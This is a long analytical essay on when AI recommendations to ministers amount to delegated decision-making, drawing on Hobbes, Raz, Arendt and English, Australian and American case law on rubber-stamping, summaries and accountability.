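# AI Advice to Ministers: When Influence Becomes Delegated Authority

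## Advice, command and delegation

Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to summarise files, draft papers and recommend decisions. Some ministers ask chatbots questions, and Albania has given an AI system, Diella, a minister's title. The law on who may govern has changed much less. A statute typically gives a power to "the minister" or "the Secretary of State", and whoever holds that office has to make the decision. Rulers have long relied on better-informed advisers, so philosophers and lawyers had worked out much about advice, orders and delegation before machines could make recommendations.

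Suppose a minister must decide whether to renew the licence of a chemical works. An AI system condenses 900 pages of inspection reports, objections from neighbours and letters from the company into a two-page summary that recommends refusal. The minister reads the summary, finds nothing odd in it and signs the refusal, and 200 people lose their jobs. The letter carries the minister's name, but it is unclear whether the minister made the decision. The minister never weighed the neighbours' objections against the jobs, and would very likely have signed a renewal if the summary had recommended one.

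### Hobbes on counsel

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people confuse advice with commands because both use the imperative. "Do this" can be a general's order or a friend's advice, and we can tell which only from who is speaking, to whom, and on what occasion.

Hobbes distinguished command from counsel by the reason the speaker offers. Someone who commands says "do this" "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it". Someone who gives counsel argues from the benefit to the hearer. In one of his examples from scripture, Jesus's instruction to "go into the village over against you" and fetch the ass is a command, because the disciples' only reason for going is that their master wants it. "Sell all thou hast" is counsel, because the seller is promised treasure in heaven.

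Hobbes argued that a promise of obedience can bind a person to do as a superior commands, but nobody has to do as an adviser counsels, because "the hurt of not following it is his own". The exception is someone who covenants to follow counsel, which turns it into a command. On this view, a minister who undertakes in advance to adopt whatever the system recommends is no longer taking advice, even if every recommendation is still headed "for consideration".

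The argument about hurt fits private life better than government. If the minister ignores a sound warning about the chemical works, the people who live beside it suffer. A minister is free to reject advice because the law assigns the decision to the minister's office and gives the adviser no authority over it.

Hobbes also concluded that whoever asks for counsel "cannot in equity accuse or punish it", since asking permits the adviser to answer as the adviser thinks best. The person who demands counsel, he wrote, is the author of it. The minister in the example could not, then, fairly blame the two pages. Hobbes limited this rule to fairness between the person who asks and the person who answers. A subject who counsels another to break the law can still be punished, whether the advice comes from malice or ignorance. He also called counsellors corrupt if they press advice for their own advantage,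 which would cover a supplier that tuned its system to favour its other clients.

Hobbes also thought that a good counsellor's interests should not conflict with those of the person who asks, and that the reasoning should be firm and plain, without appeals to "authority of books". A ruler does better to hear counsellors one at a time, because in private the ruler can interrupt them and test their grounds. Where infallible rules exist, as in geometry, Hobbes thought that no amount of experience could equal the counsel of someone who knows the rule. He did not object to deference as such, but he wanted the person who decides to be able to examine the grounds of the advice "when there is need".

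In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, David Owens points out a flaw in the definition of command. A friend who asks for help moving house also offers little reason beyond "I'm asking you", yet is making a request. For Owens, a person who gives a command communicates an intention to put someone under an obligation by that very communication.

### Raz on what an order replaces

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained how such an obligation affects the hearer's own thinking, chiefly in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In a later article, *The Problem of Authority*, he described the problem as how anybody could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another".

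Raz argues that an authority should weigh, on people's behalf, the reasons for and against what they might do, and issue a directive that reflects the result. The directive then takes the place of those reasons. Benjamin McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes Raz's central thesis that an authoritative requirement is not weighed alongside the other reasons, but "should exclude and take the place of some of them". Raz called a requirement of this kind a pre-emptive reason. As Thomas Bustamante (2021) explains in *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law*, someone who weighed both the order and the reasons behind it would count the same reasons twice.

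Owens gives the example of a soldier whose officer orders him to confiscate a car. Taking the car will inconvenience its owner and cause ill feeling between the army and the town. These are real reasons against taking it, but the officer should already have considered them, and the soldier should not reopen them. The soldier still has to take some reasons into account, however, such as the fact that the owner will die without the car, if that is the case.

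Raz's "normal justification thesis" holds that people should accept an authority if they would act better on the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by working things out alone. The wording does not limit this test to officers and legislatures, so an enthusiast for AI in government could use it to argue for accepting the authority of a system with a good record. But the test concerns whether a person ought to accept an authority, and it does not show that a minister may lawfully do so when using a power that parliament meant the minister to exercise.

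Bustamante discusses an objection by the legal philosopher Margaret Martin, who argues that people can find out whether a directive is legitimate only by comparing it with the reasons it is supposed to replace, in which case it has not replaced them. Raz had anticipated this objection and argued that people can check whether an authority stayed within its limits without repeating its reasoning. Bustamante gives the example of the Brazilian Senate's removal of President Dilma Rousseff in 2016. He says most lawyers in Brazil thought the decision was wrong on the merits, but very few argued that it was void, because the Senate had acted within its jurisdiction.

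The reply helps clarify what "human review" of a machine's recommendation involves. A minister can confirm that the system was built for chemical licences, that it read the right file and that nobody tampered with it. These checks concern jurisdiction and do not address whether the company should lose its licence. A minister who makes only these checks is treating the recommendation much as the soldier treats the order.

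### Deferring to an expert

Ministers defer to experts every day without being thought to have surrendered their office. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains why by distinguishing two kinds of authority. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, provides reasons to *believe* something, while a practical authority issues directives, which are reasons to *act*.

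Deference on facts can still be fairly complete. McMyler quotes Raz as holding that a person who wants to benefit from expert advice must let it "pre-empt my own assessment of the evidence". If a toxicologist reports that the works' solvent causes cancer at a given dose, a minister who averages that report with a private hunch will end up with a less accurate belief. But the report doesn't settle how much risk justifies the loss of 200 jobs, which is a value judgement, so the minister can accept the whole report and still renew the licence. A recommendation to refuse the licence is different, because someone or something has already decided how much weight to give the jobs. A minister who defers to that recommendation as if it were a toxicology finding also defers on the decision.

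McMyler doubts that every kind of deference involves authority. Raz himself defines exercising authority as a kind of act that people generally perform to change what others have reason to do. Someone who copies a neighbour's gardening techniques is not obeying the neighbour, because the neighbour has not told anyone to do anything. By the same reasoning, officials who routinely adopt a system's risk scores may give those scores decisive weight entirely through their own conduct, without an order from anyone.

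Owens goes further, writing that when I follow my doctor's advice or grant a friend's request, I "allow my friend or my doctor to make the decision for me". The decision passes to someone else even though nobody has given a command. A patient may even be obliged to follow the doctor's advice, for example after promising an insurance company to do so, but that obligation comes from the promise, not from the advice itself.

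In Owens's view, only a command (or coercion) transfers responsibility along with the decision. The soldier can send the angry car owner to the officer. By contrast, when James leaves his family for the day because his friend Tom has asked for help, his family may blame Tom as well, but James still has to answer for going. If Owens is right, a minister who follows advice without thinking no longer makes the decision but is still fully responsible for it.

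Not everyone accepts the claim about commands. Owens reports the objection that blame depends on what a person knew and wanted, which a superior's declaration cannot change, and he concedes that "just obeying orders" does not excuse an atrocity. The claim about advice is easier to defend, and it is the one that applies to ministers, since an AI system has no legal authority to give them orders.

### More than advice, less than a command

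A recipient is free to reject advice and should judge it on its reasons, but should follow a command because of who gives it, whatever its merits. Some recommendations fit neither description, including those of the Roman Senate. *Latenz der Macht* (Oliver Kohns, 2016) sets out the account that the German historian Theodor Mommsen gave in *Römisches Staatsrecht* (1888), his work on Roman constitutional law. In Mommsen's reading, the Senate of the Republic made no decisions of its own. It advised the magistrates, the officials who carried out the business of government, and they could always decline to follow its advice. Yet that advice carried more weight than ordinary advice. Mommsen called the Senate's position eminent and effective, but also undefined and without formal foundation. The Romans called it *auctoritas*.

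Hannah Arendt's 1950s essay *What Is Authority?* (2017) made famous Mommsen's description of the Roman Senate's authority as "more than advice and less than a command", or advice that one "may not safely ignore". She traced *auctoritas* to *augere*, to augment, because the senators added the standing they had inherited from the city's founders to decisions that other people made. They did not need to phrase their advice as a command or use force to be heard. Arendt quotes a Latin formula that places power with the people and authority with the Senate.

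Arendt thought that authority of this kind excludes persuasion as well as force. Kohns cites her example of a father, who can lose his authority either by beating his child or by arguing with the child. Kohns concludes that authority is a situation in which people have agreed to defer before anyone speaks, not a kind of utterance. The wording of a recommendation is therefore poor evidence of how it works. A paper worded "the minister may wish to consider" can still leave the minister no practical choice.

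In a modern version, a department's rules might let the minister overrule the AI system only by giving written reasons, which the opposition could obtain and read out if something went wrong. Each recommendation would come with a figure for the system's past accuracy. The minister would be as free in law as any Roman magistrate to reject the advice, but doing so would take an afternoon and might end the minister's career, while accepting it would take no effort and carry no personal risk.

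The comparison has limits. Kohns suspects that Mommsen read some modern ideas of authority back into Rome, so *auctoritas* is more useful as a type of authority than as a historical account. Senators' advice also carried weight because of their ancestors, whereas a machine's depends on its reputation for being right, which a few public failures could destroy.

### Delegation and what resembles it

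In public law, delegation is the transfer of a legal power to decide from the person who holds it to someone or something else. The delegate's decision then takes effect without the original holder having to make it again. A statute may permit delegation expressly, or a court may find that it does so by implication. Delegation differs from the Carltona principle in English law, under which an official's decision counts in law as the minister's own, so no power is transferred.

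Influence, however strong, does not transfer power. An adviser may change the minister's mind, but the minister still makes the decision. Help with preparation, which no minister could govern without, covers the work that comes before the decision: gathering evidence, summarising it and drafting the letter.

De facto delegation occurs when the office-holder still signs but another's judgement determines the outcome. Philosophers similarly say that a state has "de facto authority" when people generally obey its orders, whether or not it has any right to give them. Both terms describe what happens in practice and leave open whether it is lawful.

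Preparing a decision for a minister can become de facto delegation without anyone intending it. Suppose 400 towns apply for flood-defence grants and there is money for 20. A system ranks the applications, and officials give the top 30 to the minister, who studies them for a week and picks 20. The ranking decided the outcome for the other 370 towns, whose applications the minister never saw. How bad that is depends on whether the minister chose the criteria, could have called for the other files, and was told they existed, none of which can be learned from the minister's signature.

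English courts have not distinguished very rigorously between advice, command and delegation. Cornerstone Barristers' *Delegation of Functions*, a practitioners' guide to the case law, observes that decision-makers often follow technical advice from sources "which are not directly accountable", and that judges look for limits that are workable under modern conditions. One of its three topics is rubber-stamping, or approving a recommendation without considering it. Oliver Butler, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, traces the principle against delegation to Britain in the 1940s. The principle was ostensibly meant to preserve political accountability by keeping discretion with the decision-maker. He says it has become a permissive doctrine that makes extensive delegation easier, and asks whether it still suits an administration that uses algorithms.

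### Responsibility and accountability

In Westminster systems, a minister answers to parliament for what the department does, including the work of officials the minister has never met. The best-known British case is Crichel Down. In 1954 Thomas Dugdale, the minister of agriculture, resigned over the way officials had handled some farmland in Dorset that the Air Ministry had bought compulsorily before the war. The home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, then told the House of Commons that a minister must defend an official who carried out the minister's explicit order, but need not defend conduct that the minister disapproved of and had not known about. Even then, he said, the minister must account to parliament for what went wrong. In practice, ministers rarely resign over officials' mistakes, but they routinely have to explain them.

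Maxwell Fyfe's statement shows why responsibility and accountability need separate words. Responsibility concerns whose decision it was and who is at fault if it was bad. Accountability is a relation in which one person can demand an explanation and another has to give it and bear the consequences. The minister who knew nothing of the official's conduct is accountable without being at fault, while an adviser who writes a careless paper is at fault but may never be questioned in public. Responsibility and accountability are even easier to separate when an AI system is involved. Its output may have settled the outcome, but it has no post to lose, so the minister, the officials who chose it or the company that built it must provide the explanation. If each of them can truthfully point to another, nobody properly answers for the harm, which writers on the subject call an accountability gap.

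### Two short answers that fail

The law's starting point supports the argument that an AI's contribution was only advice if a human signed the decision. The signature shows who held the power, and usually who will have to explain the decision, but not whose judgement settled it. A minister who signs 300 refusals in an afternoon has given each one less than a minute. Hobbes's minister who has promised to follow all counsel would also sign. Lawyers call signing without exercising judgement rubber-stamping, and they recognise that a signature alone does not prove that the signer made the decision.

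A record of agreement does not prove obedience, so the opposite answer, "the human always agrees, so it was command", does not follow. Two competent judges of the same files will agree most of the time without either deferring to the other. Suppose the minister and the system each get 98 yes-or-no cases in 100 right and their errors are unrelated. They will agree in about 96 cases in 100 (0.98 × 0.98, plus the 0.02 × 0.02 in which both are wrong), and they will agree on every case in about 45 per cent of 20-case runs. An auditor who saw only such a run could not tell whether the minister had read every file or none.

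A minister may also agree with every paper because the papers follow the minister's own views. An experienced adviser learns what the minister wants and recommends it, and a supplier can tune a system to the minister's past decisions. Owens makes the underlying point that a person obeys an order only when its source moves them to act, and that many people do what an authority commands for reasons of their own.

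A few disagreements with the system are weak evidence that a minister is judging its recommendations. A minister might overrule it in five cases out of a hundred, all trivial or all in the minister's own constituency, and sign the other 95 unread. It would be more telling to know how the minister would have handled a bad recommendation, but a tally of past decisions shows this only if some of the recommendations were bad.

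### Four questions

Four questions, drawn from the distinctions above, separate the cases better than either short answer. They are a working tool, and no court applies them as a test.

1. **Power:** who holds the legal power to decide?
2. **Judgement:** whose judgement settled the outcome?
3. **Departure:** could the office-holder have departed from the recommendation, and would they have done so if it had been wrong?
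4. **Answerability:** who answers for the decision, and to whom?

Whether a minister could depart from the advice and whether the minister would are separate questions, because they can have different answers. The first depends on legal freedom, time, information and the consequences of refusing, while the second depends on habit and attention. The Roman magistrates Mommsen described, for example, could always refuse the Senate's advice but usually followed it.

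A human private secretary is a good first case because few people regard the post as a threat to the constitution. In Britain, the private secretary is a civil servant who runs the minister's office, chooses which papers go into the evening box, and clips a note to the front of each. Suppose the secretary writes on the note about the chemical works, "officials recommend refusal; I agree; the union's letter is at the back". The minister holds the power to decide. If the minister reads the note and the union's letter, and thinks about it before writing "agreed", the judgement is also the minister's, although the secretary has shaped it by choosing what the minister saw first.

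The minister could depart from the advice by writing "no" and would face nothing worse than an awkward morning. Colleagues can estimate how likely the minister is to do so because they remember the papers that came back with angry comments in the margin. The minister answers to parliament for the refusal, while the secretary answers to civil service superiors, who can ask why the union's letter was at the back.

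De facto delegation can happen without AI, for example if the same minister initials the whole box of papers unread. The minister still holds the legal power to close the works and still answers to parliament for the decision. But the secretary, or whoever wrote the paper underneath the note, made the judgement, and the minister would have approved a wrong recommendation along with the rest.

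## Ministers who signed what someone else had decided

A minister who initials a box of papers unread has left the decisions to officials. Under English law, many of those decisions would be valid even if the minister had never seen the box. The rule comes from a wartime dispute over a factory that the government requisitioned under the Defence (General) Regulations 1939. The regulations gave the power to the Commissioners of Works, but an assistant secretary, a civil servant in the ministry, made the decision. The owner, a company called Carltona, argued that a commissioner should have made it in person.

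The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Lord Greene reasoned that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", words Lord Kerr later quoted in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). Ministers had made thousands of requisitions, and Lord Greene said the regulation could not have meant them to consider each one personally. His constitutional reason was that ministers answer to parliament for whatever officials do under their authority. A minister who gave important work to someone too junior to do it competently would have to answer for that choice too.

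Under the Carltona principle, officials use their own judgement to exercise powers that belong to the minister. The minister need not take part at all, so it doesn't matter whether the minister would have departed from the officials' view. Lord Greene relied mainly on parliament to hold the minister to account. In an extract in the case note *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, he limited judges to checking that the executive had stayed within its powers and acted in good faith, though courts now review official decisions much more closely.

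### Powers that only the minister may use

Parliament can require a minister to decide in person. The issue in R v Adams was whether it had done so for internment, the detention of terrorist suspects without trial in Northern Ireland. In July 1973 a minister of state, who ranks below the secretary of state, signed an interim custody order against Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin. Adams twice tried to escape and received prison sentences totalling four and a half years. In 2009 he learned of a 1974 legal opinion, found among old government papers, in which the attorney general's legal adviser had concluded that a court would probably require the secretary of state to have considered the case personally. There was no evidence that the secretary of state, William Whitelaw, had done so.

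The power to make an order arose where "it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was suspected of terrorism. A separate paragraph allowed a secretary of state, minister of state or under secretary to sign the order. Lord Kerr, writing for a unanimous court, saw no reason for the legislation to separate making an order from signing it if a junior minister could do both. He also considered how serious the power was, since it could keep a person in custody without trial, perhaps indefinitely. The work would not have overwhelmed the secretary of state, because Merlyn Rees, who held the post from March 1974, had considered every order himself. The court quashed Adams's convictions 45 years after the second.

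Workload had counted in favour of delegation in *Doody*, a case from the early 1990s about the minimum terms that life prisoners had to serve. The home secretary had let junior ministers set some of them. There were 274 mandatory life cases to consider in 1990 alone, and the statute did not require a personal decision. Lord Justice Staughton saw nothing irrational in sharing the task with junior ministers, who had the same advice from officials and were also "answerable to Parliament".

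Lord Kerr's provisional view was that courts should not presume that the Carltona principle applies, but should look at the statute's framework and wording and the seriousness of the consequences. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* suggests that government may have to rethink its general understanding that officials can act for a minister unless a statute clearly prevents it. Daly (2020), in *Escape from Carltona?*, also read the judgment as casting doubt on how far the principle extends.

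The ruling has critics, as the title of Policy Exchange's *The Supreme Court's misunderstanding in the Gerry Adams case* (2020) shows. One can read the paragraph on signing in the opposite way to Lord Kerr. Parliament may have assumed that others could act for the secretary of state, and used the signing rule to keep so grave a power out of civil servants' hands. On that reading, the junior minister's order was valid. On both readings, the order's validity depends on what parliament intended, not on the signature alone.

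### The wrong minister

The Carltona principle covers people in the minister's own department. It does not help a minister who leaves a decision to another department's minister. This problem arose in *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government*, a 1970 planning case. The local planning authority refused a company permission to dig gravel from farmland, and the company appealed to the minister of housing, who had the legal power to decide. The minister of agriculture objected to the loss of good farmland.

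The housing minister dismissed the company's appeal because the minister of agriculture opposed mineral working on the land. The decision letter explained that the housing minister's policy did not allow mineral working in areas reserved for agriculture if the minister of agriculture opposed it.

Mr Justice Willis quashed the decision. He accepted that the housing minister could have a planning policy and that the court had no say in its content. But under this policy, every such appeal depended only on whether the minister of agriculture objected, regardless of how badly the district needed gravel or how well the company promised to restore the fields. The housing minister had in effect delegated the decision to a colleague whom parliament had not authorised to make it.

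Lawyers say that office-holders act under dictation when they let another person's view decide a matter they must decide themselves. The label doesn't quite fit Lavender, because the minister of agriculture only objected, and the housing minister's own policy turned that objection into a veto. In Hobbes's covenant to follow counsel, the person who receives the advice also makes it binding.

The same objection would have been lawful advice if the housing minister had weighed it against everything else. Willis accepted that the objection might then properly have been decisive. The minister could even have kept a policy of usually refusing, if he was willing to consider whether this farm was an exception. In a 1987 Australian immigration case, Justice Gummow described the duty as being "ready in a proper case to depart from any applicable policy". Even then, the company might well have lost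 on the same objection and after a very similar letter. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether the housing minister decided the appeal, and the best evidence is the answer to the third of the four questions, about departure.

Under Lavender, a public body can still rely on someone else's assessment. In 2005 Ealing council challenged the Audit Commission's plan to use another body's performance assessment when rating English councils. The appeal court accepted the practice, given that the other body had the appropriate skills. An assessment of how well a service performs is closer to the toxicologist's report than to the recommendation to refuse the licence. The minister of agriculture's objection in Lavender, by contrast, was already a view about what should happen to the land.

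### Seven hundred pages in 43 minutes

The court's task was easy because the housing minister had explained the arrangement in a letter. More often the paperwork is in order and judges have to infer what happened. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), three judges inferred it largely from how little time the minister had spent on the decisions.

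Australia's immigration minister had cancelled the visas of two men, Carrascalao and Taulahi, who had criminal records and past links to motorcycle gangs. Carrascalao had come from East Timor at the age of seven and Taulahi from Tonga at 12, and both had children who were Australian citizens. The minister used a power that required no hearing beforehand and that a statute reserved to the minister personally. At 4.15 pm on 14 December 2016, the Federal Court set aside both cancellations and ordered the men's immediate release from detention.

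Officials had expected to lose. More than two weeks earlier they had warned the minister's office that the men would have to be freed, and his chief of staff had asked for urgent advice on how to prevent it. On the evening of the ruling, officials emailed the minister's Brisbane office a new file of about 370 pages on Carrascalao at 7.37 pm and one of about 330 pages on Taulahi at 7.43 pm. At 7.49 pm one of the minister's staff texted a colleague in the department that he "should have it sorted in 40 min". The minister cancelled Taulahi's visa again at 8.18 pm and Carrascalao's at 8.25 pm.

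The judges allowed five minutes to print and collate the first file, and calculated that the minister had at most 43 minutes for both files, or about 16 pages a minute. If he had dealt with the men one after the other, he would have had up to 30 minutes for Taulahi and 13 for Carrascalao.

The judges did not expect the minister to read 700 pages, but they said he at least had to understand the department's two submissions, decide whether he needed to look at the attachments, and review two statements of reasons. The submissions and statements alone came to 41 pages. He also had to circle his choices on several forms and fill in the date, time and place by hand.

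Both statements of reasons contained many claims that the minister had "considered", "noted" or "had regard to" particular matters. Officials had written the statements in advance, on the assumption that he would cancel the visas, and he signed them without changing a word. The judges held that such phrases should report real states of mind, and that forming so many of them takes time. Even a sincere belief that he had considered everything would not settle the matter. The judges inferred that he had not engaged in the "active intellectual process" that the law required, and they were more confident in this inference because neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence.

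Officials were probably giving the minister what he wanted rather than imposing their own preference. The chief of staff's email referred to the importance he attached to the policy's success, and the judges inferred that the policy included keeping men like these in detention. But he could have had a general wish to keep gang members in detention without ever having thought about Taulahi's two daughters, one of whom had special needs. Formally, he had every opportunity to depart from the drafts, since the decision page listed outcomes in which the men kept their visas and the forms let him circle "please discuss".

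The ruling is narrower than it might seem from the figure of 43 minutes. The judges stressed that they would not make such a finding lightly or without clear evidence, and that they had not assessed whether the men deserved to keep their visas. The minister had decided both cases before, which they counted only slightly in his favour because seven or eight months had passed. Carrascalao separately complained that the minister had paid "lip service" to his lawyer's letter saying that he had left the gang. He lost on that point because the letter and its enclosures were short, the department had summarised them, and nobody alleged that the summary was wrong. So a minister with too little time for a whole case may still have considered one part of it. Donnelly (2018) criticises the judgment in *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits* but accepts its central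 finding about the case as a whole.

### What a summary has to contain

The leading authority on how far a minister may rely on a department's summaries is *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), in which a minister had to decide whether to grant land in the Northern Territory to its traditional Aboriginal owners. A mining company had told the government in writing that the official report on the claim understated the harm to its uranium interests, but the department's summary for the minister left this out. The minister's lawyers argued that he was entitled to rely on his department's summaries. The High Court of Australia agreed that he was, within limits, but held that the decision could not stand because of the omission.

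Chief Justice Gibbs said in that case that a minister need not read all the relevant papers and may reasonably rely on a summary of the facts. But the summary must bring to the minister's attention every material fact that the minister is bound to consider and that "cannot be dismissed as insignificant or insubstantial".

The English Court of Appeal considered the same test in *National Association of Health Stores v Secretary of State for Health* (2005), a challenge to a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava. Officials had not told the minister about an expert's research that the health stores thought important. The court held that when a minister makes a decision personally, only what the minister actually learned counts. It rejected the argument that, under the Carltona principle, the minister knew whatever officials knew. But it also held that a minister needs only the information that is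 too important to leave out, and it upheld the ban.

A minister who relies on a summary is therefore only as well informed, in law, as the summary makes them, even if an AI system has processed every page of the file or a human assistant has read it all. In a 1996 case about an Aboriginal heritage site, an adviser read the public's representations on the minister's behalf, but the minister never received them or discussed them with the adviser. The Federal Court held that the minister had not considered them.

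The Carrascalao judges set out three limits on the use of summaries. A materially deficient summary may lead a court to infer that the minister did not decide properly. A summary may be unsuitable for an argument, as opposed to an assertion of fact, because an argument can lose its force when condensed. And if officials tell the minister to read the underlying documents, as they did in both these cases, the summary may not be enough.

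*Tickner v Chapman*, a 1995 case, concerned a minister's express duty to consider a report and the public's representations. Justice Burchett held that a minister may have help in finding out what documents contain, but may not simply rely on "an assessment of their worth made by others". Justice Kiefel went further, saying that a minister who read only a summary of the representations would be considering "someone else's view of them". The Carrascalao judges did not adopt her stricter approach for visa cancellations, so how much a minister must read depends on the statute.

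### The ministerial submission

Courts can reconstruct these decisions because of the way governments prepare them. In Britain, officials usually ask a minister for a decision in a paper called a submission, for which a named official takes responsibility. The submission sets out what the minister has to decide and by when, describes the options, and includes a recommendation and supporting documents. The minister's private office sends back the answer, and the department files it. Anyone who later investigates the decision can find out who gave the advice, which alternatives the minister saw and what the minister replied.

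The Australian papers went further, with separate pages for the minister to note the advice, choose an outcome and adopt the reasons. Yet this record eventually supplied much of the evidence that he had not thought about the cases. In November 2026 the Institute for Government's *How to improve the ministerial submissions system* called the British system "outdated and dysfunctional".

Officials in Britain may already use AI to draft these papers. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2026), the technology minister Ian Murray described the government's AI Knowledge Hub, which includes guidance on prompts for producing draft submissions. Officials must read the draft, check that it is accurate and relevant to their policy work, and verify its sources. Under the government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, they should also cite the tool in a footnote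 if they use its output, even with small changes. Readers can use AI too. The Institute for Government has described Redbox, a Whitehall tool that can summarise the policy recommendations in submissions.

Together, these uses could leave a minister reading an AI summary of an AI draft, with an official's name at the bottom. An official who has checked the draft and could defend its recommendation under questioning has adopted it, and the name reflects that official's judgement as it would on any other advice. But if the official only skimmed the draft, the name is no better evidence of judgement than the minister's signature in Carrascalao. The requirement to read and check is right, but officials who are short of time can neglect it just as ministers can.

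### Which tests carry over to software

The test in Lavender applies almost unchanged to AI advice, because the fault lay in the deciding minister's own policy. If a minister announced that no chemical works would get a licence unless an AI system rated it as acceptable, the system would hold the veto that the minister of agriculture held in 1970. This would be harder to defend, because the minister of agriculture, unlike the system, answered to parliament. The rating would be lawful advice if the minister understood what it measured, considered the company's reasons for disputing it and was willing to grant a licence despite a bad score.

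The time a minister spent on a decision is more likely to lose its force as a test. Forty-three minutes was too short for two files of that size, but it is ample for two two-page summaries. A minister with a good AI system could read everything put in front of him, think hard about it and still not know about a letter that should have changed his mind. The dispute would then be about what the summary left out, as it was in Peko-Wallsend.

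Omissions are harder to discover than haste. The mining company knew what it had written to the government, so it could point to what the summary left out. Someone who never sees the summary, or who does not know what else was in the file, cannot do the same. An official who left out a letter can be asked under oath why they did so, and in Carrascalao several officials gave sworn statements about what had happened that evening. A language model cannot testify, and any explanation it gives of its summary may not describe how it arrived at the text. A court would need the original documents, the instructions given to the system, its output and evidence from whoever checked it.

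The warning about summarising arguments also matters more. A system can accurately report that neighbours "raised concerns about odour and traffic", but the minister would not learn that one of them had used dates and wind readings to show that the company's monitoring was unreliable.

### Whether Carltona could cover a machine

If an official's decision can count as the minister's under the Carltona principle, perhaps a machine's could too. The argument from workload is at least as strong as it was in 1943, since departments now decide far more cases than ministers could read. The minister would also remain answerable, because Lord Greene expected a minister who picked an incompetent official to explain the choice to parliament, and a minister who picked an unreliable system could be made to do the same. The principle also never depended on the minister knowing how the official had reasoned.

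But Lord Greene was describing work done by "responsible officials", and Staughton defended the use of junior ministers partly because they held office under the Crown and answered to parliament themselves. An AI system holds no office. No superior can discipline it, and a select committee cannot call it to give evidence. Officials can also pass doubtful cases up the chain of command. Designers can make a system refer difficult cases to a person, but it will miss those it fails to recognise as difficult.

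Statutory wording causes a further problem, because many powers arise when something "appears" to the minister or when the minister is "satisfied" of it. An official can be satisfied on the minister's behalf, but it is much less clear that software can be satisfied of anything. Some legislatures have therefore passed statutes that treat a computer's decision as the minister's. A legislature that expressly lets computers make some decisions has probably not let them make the rest by saying nothing, although supporters of a wider Carltona principle could say that such statutes only remove doubt. The judges reasoned similarly in *Oladehinde*, a deportation case that Lord Kerr discussed in Adams. Because parliament had expressly barred officials from using certain powers, they held that its silence about another power in the same Act meant that officials could use it.

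Where no person considers the individual file, the case against applying the Carltona principle to an AI system is stronger than the case for it. Ministers' heavy workload means they need help, which officials already give them, but it doesn't follow that parliament has dispensed with a human decision. If an official uses a system's recommendation and then decides, the Carltona principle applies in the ordinary way and the decision is the minister's. But a court could still ask whether the official considered the matter, as the Australian judges asked about the minister. If the official approved the recommendation without reading it, the Carltona principle does not make up for that lack of consideration.

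## Advice and delegation when the adviser is outside government

The Carltona principle covers officials in the minister's own department, but private companies build most of the AI models that ministries use. A minister cannot discipline a company's engineers, and the company may change a model for reasons unrelated to the minister's work. American and European judges have ruled directly on when a public body may rely on outsiders' help and when it has given them its power to decide, although their rulings don't bind a minister in London or Canberra and the leading ones did not concern AI.

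### The FCC and the state regulators

The main American authority is *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. A 1996 Act let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telecoms regulator, make established telephone companies lease parts of their networks to new competitors. Congress told the FCC to decide which parts, and to consider whether competitors would be "impaired" without them.

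The FCC found that competitors throughout the country needed the established companies' switches to serve homes and small businesses. A competitor with its own switch had to wait for a technician to disconnect and rewire each new customer's line by hand. But the cost of this work varied from place to place, so the FCC let each state's regulator make exceptions.

Some of the instructions to the states were precise. For example, a state had to end the leasing of switches in any market with at least three competitors besides the established company. But the states had almost unlimited discretion to decide what counted as a market, so they could change the number of competitors by redrawing a market's boundary. Where a market had too few competitors, the state had to judge whether competition was feasible anyway. A company that disliked the result could ask the FCC for a ruling, but the FCC did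 not promise to give one.

The FCC argued that it could delegate its power because Congress had not forbidden it. Judge Stephen Williams, writing for the court, held that this is true only of delegation to subordinates. Courts presume that a federal agency may let its own staff decide, unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise. They presume that it may not delegate to outsiders unless there is positive evidence that Congress allowed it.

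Williams reasoned that an agency is still plainly responsible when a subordinate decides, but that handing power to an outsider can make it less clear who is accountable. He added that an outsider is less likely to share the agency's aims, so policy may drift from what Congress intended. He applied the same rule to state governments and private organisations, although state regulators are public bodies with their own democratic credentials. A software company has no such credentials, and its other customers may want different things from its product.

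Stephenson (2023) recalls in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* that the earlier cases seemed "a confusing mess" to a new law clerk, and credits Williams with putting them in order.

### What an outsider may contribute

The FCC had cited several cases in which agencies relied on outsiders. Williams answered that those agencies had kept the decision for themselves, and he sorted the outsiders' contributions into three kinds.

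An agency may make an outsider's approval a condition of its own approval. The superintendent of Fire Island, a protected seashore in New York, gave vehicle permits only to people who already had permits from a neighbouring town. The court accepted such conditions if the outsider's decision was reasonably connected to the agency's. The FCC had gone much further by letting the states decide almost the whole question of impairment.

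Outsiders may also gather facts. One federal body hired a contractor to survey residential psychiatric centres, then decided for itself which to certify. The FCC also described the states' work as fact-finding, but Williams disagreed because defining a market and applying a general standard to it take judgement.

Finally, an agency may ask outsiders for advice and policy recommendations, as long as it makes the final decision. In an earlier case, a board that controlled the District of Columbia's finances had unlawfully let a private board of trustees run the city's schools. The judges suggested that the same trustees could lawfully have served as advisers.

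Williams treated rubber-stamping as the limit on advice. An agency may not approve other people's decisions "under the guise of seeking their 'advice'", and vaguely claiming the final say does not make this lawful. On this view, an agency that rubber-stamps has delegated its power, which is unlawful without authority from Congress. A ministry could therefore fail the test even if it labelled every model output a "recommendation" and required an official to approve each one. The ruling gives little guidance on how to detect rubber-stamping, because the FCC had openly handed the decision to the states. The Australian judges who counted the minutes in Carrascalao offer more help.

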